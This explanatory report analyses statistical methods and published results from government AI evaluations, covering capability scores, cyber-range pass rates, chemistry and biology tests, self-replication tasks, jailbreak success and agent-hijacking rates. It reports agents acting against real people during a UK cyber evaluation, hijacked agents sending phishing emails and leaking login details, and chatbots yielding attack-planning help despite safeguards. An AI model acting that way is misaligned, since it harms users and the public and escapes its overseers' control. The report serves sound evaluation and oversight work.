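NIST advises evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are reporting. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published five months later, doesn't do so.

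### Item response theory

CAISI summarises results from many benchmarks using item response theory (IRT), treating each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. An average score would depend on how many easy tasks the benchmarks contain, and it would be unfair if some models had not taken every test.

CAISI uses the simplest version, with one parameter per task:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

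An AI model's chance of success on a task, p, depends on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the models' recorded successes and failures. This puts models on one scale even if they took partly different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold change in the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 90% chance has odds of 9. For two models, the ratio of their odds on any given task is:

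odds ratio = 10^(gap in points / 400)

In its spring evaluation, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times (10^1.15) DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time, and if DeepSeek solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time.

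Both estimates have a 95% interval of ±28 points. If their errors are independent, the interval for the gap is about ±40 points, so the odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18. The order of these two models is not in doubt. But CAISI put GPT-5.4 mini at 749 ± 46, and DeepSeek's lead over it is slightly smaller than the margin of error for that lead.

Fourteen times the odds on a single task can make little difference to a benchmark score, so a large gap on the IRT scale is consistent with a small gap in pass rates. If DeepSeek had a 99% chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 1% chance on the rest, it would score 50%. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would have a 99.9% chance on the easy half and a 12% chance on the hard half, and would score 56%.

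The one-parameter model makes two strong assumptions. It treats ability as a single quantity, so one AI model can't be better than another at some kinds of work and worse at others. It also assumes that all tasks separate strong AI models from weak ones equally well, so a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten on every task. Together, these assumptions imply that the stronger AI model has a better chance of success on each task.

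CAISI's own results conflict with this. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified (87% to 81%), but GPT-5.5 scored higher on PortBench (78% to 61%). Both gaps are more than two and a half times their approximate standard errors, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Both benchmarks test software engineering, so even a separate ability score for each subject might not solve the problem.

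When models have different strengths, their overall scores depend on how the tester weights the benchmarks. CAISI gives equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain. This is reasonable, but someone worried mainly about hacking would give cyber benchmarks more weight. CAISI also fits a separate scale for cyber ability.

The assumption of equal discrimination can also fail if a task is badly written or its answers have leaked, because success then depends little on ability. The formula is also a poor fit for multiple-choice questions, because it allows a weak model's chance of success to fall towards zero, while a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. More flexible versions of IRT add parameters for discrimination and guessing but need more data. CAISI says it chose the simple version partly for its "strong predictive performance" but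 gives no figures for this in either report.

IRT also can't make up for missing evidence. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek V4 Pro and used IRT to estimate the full score, so the resulting 32% is partly a prediction. Kimi K3's place on the cyber scale is based on ExploitBench alone, so UK AISI and CAISI give it a wider interval. That interval doesn't account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other kinds of hacking. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek is eight months behind the American frontier also uses the scale and calls for the same caution.

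### Hierarchical Bayesian analysis

UK AISI has worked on a related method for small data sets, which are common because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, an explicit assumption about which values are plausible, and updates it with the test results. A hierarchical model also includes how the data are grouped, with attempts within tasks, tasks within benchmarks and benchmarks within subjects.

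A hierarchical analysis uses results on one benchmark to inform the estimate for another, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose a model scores about 75% on three large coding benchmarks and fails all five tasks on a small fourth one. An analysis of the fourth benchmark alone would estimate the model's success rate there at zero. A hierarchical analysis would give a higher estimate, because five failures are little evidence compared with the other three results. Pooling usually makes small samples less misleading. But it could hide a real exception, such as a model that is unusually good at one dangerous task, until there is enough data to outweigh the pooling.

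Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated the package on models from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Counting every question equally gives an overall score of about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. HiBayES estimated overall performance at about 65%, midway between the two subject scores. A tester could get the same midpoint by averaging the two scores, as Luettgau and colleagues more or less concede, but would then need another way to calculate the uncertainty.

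Luettgau and colleagues' work on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, is more relevant to government tests of agents. Models attempted each task about ten times, and on most tasks they either always succeeded or always failed. Extra attempts at such a task add very little information, and its pass@k and pass^k are nearly the same. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted the results better than a model that did not.

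They also criticise safety thresholds that ignore uncertainty. If a model counts as dangerous at 25%, it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as a crisis. Separating these two scores would need a margin of error of about 0.1 points, which takes roughly 720,000 independent questions. A Bayesian analysis can instead give the probability that the true rate is above 25%, and officials can then decide how much risk to accept.

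However, one of their rules for comparing models seems unsafe. If one model's interval lies entirely inside another's, they conclude that the two perform equally well. Suppose one model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of roughly 11–60%, and another succeeds in 500 of 1,000, which gives 47–53%. Under this rule, the two models would count as equal, but ten attempts are too few to support that conclusion.

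Other researchers later compared statistical methods in *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*. Its abstract reports that methods that ignore the structure of the data gave biased estimates and could suggest differences between AI models that weren't real. Hierarchical Bayesian models gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark. The paper is probably not a fully independent check on UK AISI's approach, because its statistical models are part of the HiBayES package.

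Critics of Bayesian methods usually object that the prior is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the analyst at least has to state the prior, so others can challenge it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) acknowledges that Bayesian methods have advantages for small samples, but it uses conventional methods and leaves a Bayesian version to future work.

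Both approaches can go wrong if test questions are near copies. A hundred jailbreak prompts that vary ten ideas contain less information than a hundred different ones, so the usual interval will be too narrow. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group similar prompts automatically and allow for the overlap in a hierarchical model. They report that this reduced the average error on tests of resistance to attack by 4% to 73%.

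## What pass rates have capability tests produced?

Governments have published more pass rates for hacking than for any other capability, and most come from UK AISI. The institute runs two kinds of hacking test. Narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding the flaw in a web application, and cyber ranges require a model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.

### UK AISI's narrow hacking tasks

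The narrow suite had 95 tasks in spring 2026 and 96 by July. UK AISI sorts them into four tiers by the experience a person would need to solve them. To compare new models with old ones it uses 70 of the tasks, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the number in each tier:

| Tier | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
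| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced tasks. These may require a model to reverse-engineer a compiled program, exploit a memory error, break encryption or unpack disguised malware.

In the expert-tier results from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the same figures.

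All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105 (75, 72, 55 and 51), so UK AISI probably gave each model five attempts at 21 expert tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 had three more successful attempts than Mythos Preview, which is well within the margin of error. The 17-attempt gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 is stronger evidence of a real difference, although 21 tasks is a small sample.

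A few weeks earlier, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had reported a 73% pass rate for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, averaged over five attempts of up to 50 million tokens each. New runs or a revised task set could explain the drop to 68.6%. That drop of about four points is larger than the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Models have improved quickly on the easier tiers. In late 2023 they succeeded on fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks, and by late 2025 the best averaged 50%, according to the AI Security Institute's trends report. Since at least February 2026, every leading model has solved all the basic tasks, and GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the practitioner tier. No model solved an expert task before April 2025, and the expert tier is now the only one that still separates the best models.

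UK AISI also converts these results into time horizons. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task (it has timed people on more than a third of them), then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend.

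It is hard to tell by how much they beat it, because the suite has too few difficult tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Within the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. UK AISI set the limit low to keep results comparable over time. Without the low limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

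That summer, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated a time horizon of roughly 14 hours for the best models with 50 million tokens. The suite's longest task in May took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably relies on extrapolation.

### The Last Ones

In The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps across four subnetworks and about 20 machines. It starts with access to the network but no passwords. It then looks for weaknesses, steals login details and moves from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

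Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. These are the main results since then, all with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt:

| Model | Reported | Completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 2 of 10 | About 22 |
| GPT-5.5, updated result | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
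| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Strongest US models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The average number of steps also indicates roughly how far the failed attempts got. If Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times, its seven failures ended around step 18 on average. The same calculation for Kimi K3 gives about step 15.

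The two Mythos Preview results come from different checkpoints, which are versions saved at different points in a model's development. The rise from three completions to six is only weak evidence of a real improvement, but results on a second range, Cooling Tower, give some support. The newer checkpoint completed this seven-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. The earlier failures were weak evidence about models' ability to hack industrial systems, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both got stuck on the ordinary office computers that come first.

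Pass rates on a task this long depend heavily on the token limit. No model has completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have produced a pass rate of zero for every model in the table.

But the range is easier than most real targets. It has no defenders watching the network and no defensive software, and its designers deliberately left a path through it. Models also aren't penalized for setting off alerts, so they can noisily scan every machine, which could get them cut off early on a monitored network. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

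### Kimi K3 and other open-weight models

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, after its release as an online service but before Moonshot published the weights. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and they called the results preliminary.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The strongest US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, so it earned its whole score at earlier stages, such as crashing the program or reading its memory.

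Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at The Last Ones is more worrying, despite the low rate, because anyone who downloads the model can keep trying. UK AISI and CAISI note that four closed models had already solved the range, and Kimi K3 was apparently the first model intended for open release to do so.

UK AISI had tested two other Chinese open-weight models by then. On the 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. It did less well on The Last Ones, where it matched Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. UK AISI gives less weight to the results from the ranges because it has so few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking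 skill for the next step or loses track of what it is doing in a long task.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one Opus attempt. The extra attempts only help if DeepSeek has some chance of success, and it may have almost none on The Last Ones.

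### Zero Energy

UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. That August, the institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It was ready to resume most evaluation work by 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

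The first results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, came out on 1 December 2026. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows account systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. Unlike The Last Ones, it has software that detects attacks on individual machines, and the designers planted no route through the range. The model starts on a computer with hacking tools and a network connection but no login details. To succeed, it must recover the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the research system.

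UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) add the details:

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
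|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts give a 95% Wilson interval of 76–100%. GPT-6 Astra's result is less clear because it covers only the runs the model completed. If the model got stuck in the unfinished runs, its true success rate is lower.

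The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but models solved it the first time UK AISI used it. Pass rates on the range clearly separate GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but they can't be used to rank the two Astra models. The newer Astra model was still almost three times as fast as the older one and cost less than half as much.

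The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI considers these results a lower bound on what the models can do. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human helper could improve them. However, some features of the range made the attack easier than it should have been. A configuration mistake let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The testers had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation. There was no human security team, and the simulated company kept everything on its own premises, which is unusual today.

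The results are strong evidence that the Astra models can get through a fairly well-secured network on their own, but weaker evidence that they could do so on a monitored one. Peter Haigh of the NCSC called the result a significant step up, but warned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Both successful models come from OpenAI, but UK AISI says it expects to test other companies' models. No official capability scores for Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The American centre's last broad set of results dates from July.

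### Software, science and mathematics

CAISI tested five models on nine benchmarks for its GLM-5.2 assessment. The table gives their scores in percent, with standard errors. The last column is the gap in percentage points between the best and worst models:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 38 |
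| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 16 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 10 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 | 3 |
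| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.7 ± 1.0 | 2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.0 ± 3.5 | 4 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | – | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 36 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 39 |

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and 24% in the joint test two weeks later, so small differences between the two sets of results may not mean much.

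The three mathematics benchmarks are saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate the models. On each benchmark, the best and worst models differ by only one or two problems. Mythos Preview, the strongest model on both software benchmarks, comes last on SMT 2025. Harder problems might still reveal differences in the five models' mathematical ability.

GPQA-Diamond has nearly reached the same point. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 5 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. That would be borderline evidence of a real difference if the two models had been chosen in advance, and it is weaker here because they are the best and worst of five. Scores on FrontierScience are further from the maximum, but only the largest gaps between models can be distinguished from chance.

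PortBench, which tests how well models rewrite programs in another language, separates the models much better. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 score around 80%, Opus 4.8 about 61%, and the two Chinese models just over 40%. The gaps between these three levels are far larger than the standard errors, but the scores within the top and bottom pairs are too close to rank.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a software benchmark that CAISI built itself and considers free of leaked tasks. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench and by 12 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. Leaked tasks could have narrowed the gap on SWE-Bench Verified, but so could the fact that it is an easier test, which leaves the top models less room to improve.

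### Chemistry and biology

The AI Security Institute's December 2025 trends report contains the main official results in chemistry and biology. It covers models released up to October 2025, so its scores are older than the hacking results. But it compares models with human experts, which CAISI's table doesn't.

UK AISI wrote two private sets of questions, one on biology and one on chemistry, that cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. Experts scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models first outscored the experts in biology in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than the experts in relative terms, which works out at roughly 61% of the available marks. Chemistry scores were catching up.

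Another set of questions is about experiments that have gone wrong. In biology, experts scored 44% on these questions and the best models scored a little over 80%. Every leading model that UK AISI tested in 2025 beat the experts. Some questions include photographs, such as images of bacterial colonies in a dish. On three such tasks, the experts scored 42%, 48% and 64%, and models first overtook them in mid-2025.

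These comparisons don't show that a model is a better scientist than a person with a PhD. UK AISI made the questions hard on purpose, and a broad exam favours a model that has read widely over a specialist in one field. Some of the experts weren't laboratory scientists, because the institute also accepted equivalent professionals, such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Other AI models marked the troubleshooting answers, which could introduce errors.

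In longer tasks, models write complete laboratory protocols, which AI graders score out of 10. A score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. UK AISI had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful.

Models did worse at designing plasmids, the circular DNA molecules that genetic engineers use. They could find the right sequences in online databases with little guidance, but struggled to finish a design because of errors such as joining the sequences in the wrong order.

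The experiment with non-experts comes closer to measuring danger. When people wrote a protocol for recovering a virus, their odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with a model as with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of success rates is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with a model would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

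Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it out. UK AISI says novices have succeeded at difficult laboratory work with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no pass rates, and the link may be partly because participants who tried harder also used the model more.

DualChem, a newer chemistry benchmark, came out in October 2026. Scale AI developed it in partnership with CAISSI as a private set of 600 questions about chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, and that the best reached about 67%. These are Scale's own figures, and they can't be compared with UK AISI's chemistry scores because the questions are different.

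### Working and copying themselves without help

The trends report also covers autonomy, a model's ability to complete long tasks without human help. On software tasks that experts estimated would take a person at least an hour, models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025.

UK AISI tests for self-replication with RepliBench, a set of 20 simplified versions of tasks that a model might need to complete to copy itself across the internet. They include passing an identity check to open a financial account and buying computing time from a cloud provider. The trends report tracks results on 11 of these tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

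A model that averages 60% has a lower chance than that of copying itself, because it would have to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. With four independent stages and a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The real chance was probably even lower, because the best models did well at getting money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it.

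## How often do models refuse misuse, resist attack and stay within their instructions?

A capability score doesn't show whether a model will use its skills to do harm. Government testers study that question with three kinds of test, which differ in where the harmful idea comes from:

- In a misuse test, the user asks for something harmful, and the model should refuse.
- In an agent hijacking test, the user asks for something harmless, but an attacker has hidden instructions in an email or document that the model reads. The model should ignore them.
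- In a test of whether a model stays within its instructions, nobody asks for anything harmful. The tester sets a task with limits and checks whether the model oversteps them.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried but never refused to help develop software exploits. These tests are also scored differently from capability tests, where a refusal counts as a failure.

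None of the resulting rates estimates how often a model fails in ordinary use. Testers choose situations in which failure is likely or would be serious, and most real sessions look nothing like them. The overall failure rate depends on how common each kind of situation is:

overall failure rate = sum over all kinds of use of (share of uses × failure rate in that kind)

The tests below measure how often models fail in particular situations, but not how common those situations are. If a model fails in 30% of test runs and one real session in 100,000 resembles the test, those sessions would add three failures per million to the overall rate. That is few, but a product with a billion sessions would still have 3,000 such failures.

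### Refusal of misuse

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Both percentages are shares of the requests in CAISI's set and were measured with one jailbreaking technique, so a different technique might have produced different rates. But the gap is so large that the choice of requests is unlikely to explain it, and it is probably good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker at the time.

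An attacker can keep trying, so the share of attackers who eventually succeed could be higher than 8%. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance, 20 attempts would produce at least one answer 81% of the time. The real figure may be lower, since a model may refuse some requests however often it receives them.

NIST's summary gives the number of responses but not whether they were useful. CAISI's July 2026 test of GLM-5.2 measured both compliance and the amount of relevant detail. CAISI sent each model its 30 openly malicious hacking requests without a jailbreak, and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model.

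GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. CAISI reported that the best jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed. A tester who measured only how often the model complied might conclude that a jailbreak had made it more dangerous, when an attacker would have learned less from it.

The sample has only 30 requests, so each one changes a model's compliance rate by 3.3 percentage points. Even a model that refused all 30 could have a true compliance rate of up to 11% on similar requests (95% Wilson interval).

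CAISI got a very different result when it gave GLM-5.2 practical hacking tasks with no openly malicious purpose. It used ten browser-attack tasks from ExploitBench and counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. With only ten tasks, that result is still consistent with a true refusal rate of up to 28%, but CAISI's conclusion that the safeguards allow this kind of help seems sound.

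This is probably because GLM-5.2 reacts more to a stated bad purpose than to the work itself. A criminal can leave the purpose out, so the refusal rate on openly malicious requests overstates how well the safeguards protect against a careful attacker. UK AISI and CAISI reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations in their tests. They give no rate for this.

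Blocking all such work would also hinder defenders, who need the same skills. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after the guardrails on leading American models interfered, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A test made up only of harmful requests can't detect this problem, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

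In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. Its answers also contained more relevant detail than the American models' did. Here too, public jailbreaks often made answers less detailed.

#### Expert time as a measure

UK AISI also measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to defeat them. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on a range of malicious requests. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested. Models jailbroken this way answered almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's trends report.

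Attacks succeeded against every system tested, but some systems were much harder to break than others. The trends report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new attack.

These times are useful for comparing safeguards but hard to generalise from. Finding a new attack depends partly on having the right idea, so another expert might be much faster or slower, and the report gives no range. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Its testers also sometimes have help that outsiders lack. CyberScoop reports that when they tested safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI gave them prototypes of the safeguards, models without guardrails, internal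 policy guidance and access to its monitoring models.

The time needed to break a model's safeguards also falls sharply once someone publishes an attack, because others can copy it. A developer that hosts its own model can then fix the weakness, but it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. UK AISI found that open-weight models took about as little time to break as the less well-defended closed models.

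Safeguards have improved unevenly, even among closed models. Testers broke some recent systems with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. The same model could be much harder to break on biological misuse than on other subjects, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A single figure for a model's safeguards can therefore mislead unless the tester specifies the subject.

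More capable models don't necessarily have stronger safeguards. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA-Diamond-style science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. Differences in scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). UK AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters more.

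It also warns that compliance isn't the same as risk, because a harmful-looking answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

#### The GAO's covert test

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators got usable attack information from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in less than 12 hours each, although their prompts triggered safeguards on all four, such as refusals, removed information or suspended accounts. GAO chose these platforms because survey and web traffic data showed that they were the four most used as of April 2026.

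Four successes in four tests give a 95% Wilson interval of 51–100%. Even this interval overstates what the tests show, because it treats them as a random sample. The tests covered only two scenarios, which the investigators chose with experts because the scenarios could cause serious harm.

The failure rate also depends heavily on whether it is counted by response or by test, because each test was a long exchange with many prompts. According to FedScoop, one company told the GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third got redirections towards something safer. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and apparently judged that only three fell short of its policies. That is a failure rate of less than 1% by response but 100% by test, since ChatGPT eventually supplied information that the GAO considered usable.

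Both counts can be correct. The share of tests is more relevant to the risk from a determined attacker, who needs a usable result and doesn't mind hundreds of refusals. The share of responses better describes how the safeguards worked on individual requests, but it isn't a rate for ordinary customers, because the investigators were trying to get harmful answers.

The GAO judged the plans largely viable, but MeriTalk reports that investigators produced them by combining the chatbots' responses with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the GAO didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest. One proposed date didn't match a scheduled event, and some maps were inaccurate, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The GAO changed some checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction.

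Account type may also have affected the results. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it moderates accounts differently and considers the paid American accounts GAO used less risky than free or foreign ones, so the test may not show how Grok treats other users.

OpenAI later replayed the requests with GPT-6 Astra and said that the newer model generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. IBTimes UK notes that no one outside the company has verified this. A replay is also easier to pass than a new investigation, because it continues with prompts written for the older model even after a refusal, when a person could change approach.

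### Resistance to agent hijacking

CAISI's 2025 evaluation also found that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the diverted agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

NIST gives this result as a ratio, without the actual rates. DeepSeek agents might have failed in 12% of cases and American ones in 1%, or the figures might have been 60% and 5%. The difference would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to let an agent handle its email. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the American average can't have been above about 8%.

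By July 2026 CAISI was using HijackEval, its simulated-office benchmark, which combines four malicious tasks with three places to hide an instruction, for 12 combinations. For each model and combination, CAISI tries 31 public attacks on a set of practice scenarios, then runs the most successful one on a separate test set. The result is the share of test scenarios in which that attack gets the model to perform the malicious task.

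The separate development set keeps CAISI from overstating how vulnerable a model is. If all 31 attacks had a true success rate of 10% and CAISI tried each of them on the same 30 scenarios, some would do better than 10% by luck. If their results were independent, the best of the 31 would succeed in about 22% of scenarios on average, more than twice the true rate. On new scenarios, that attack's expected success rate would again be 10%.

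Picking the best attack for each model also makes the test more realistic than using the same one on all of them, because a real attacker can practise on a copy of the product and then use whatever works. The attack success rate therefore applies to the strongest known public attack, and an average over all 31 attacks would be lower.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in the test. That is a strong result for an open-weight model, but developers can most easily prepare for public attacks. CAISI therefore ran a second test with an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. After each new candidate attack, it recorded the success rate of the best one so far.

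GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models and fewer than the closed American models. The second test is narrower than the first, with one malicious task, one hiding place and five independent searches per model, so CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. Someone could still hijack GLM-5.2 despite its score of zero on public attacks.

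These results also don't measure how often hijacking happens to real users, because every HijackEval scenario contains an attack and most emails don't. To estimate that, a company would need to know how often attackers target its agents and whether they use the public attacks or develop new ones.

Much of the evidence on newer closed models comes from their developers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to hidden instructions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but no government body seems to have published a hijacking rate for Astra.

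### Staying within instructions

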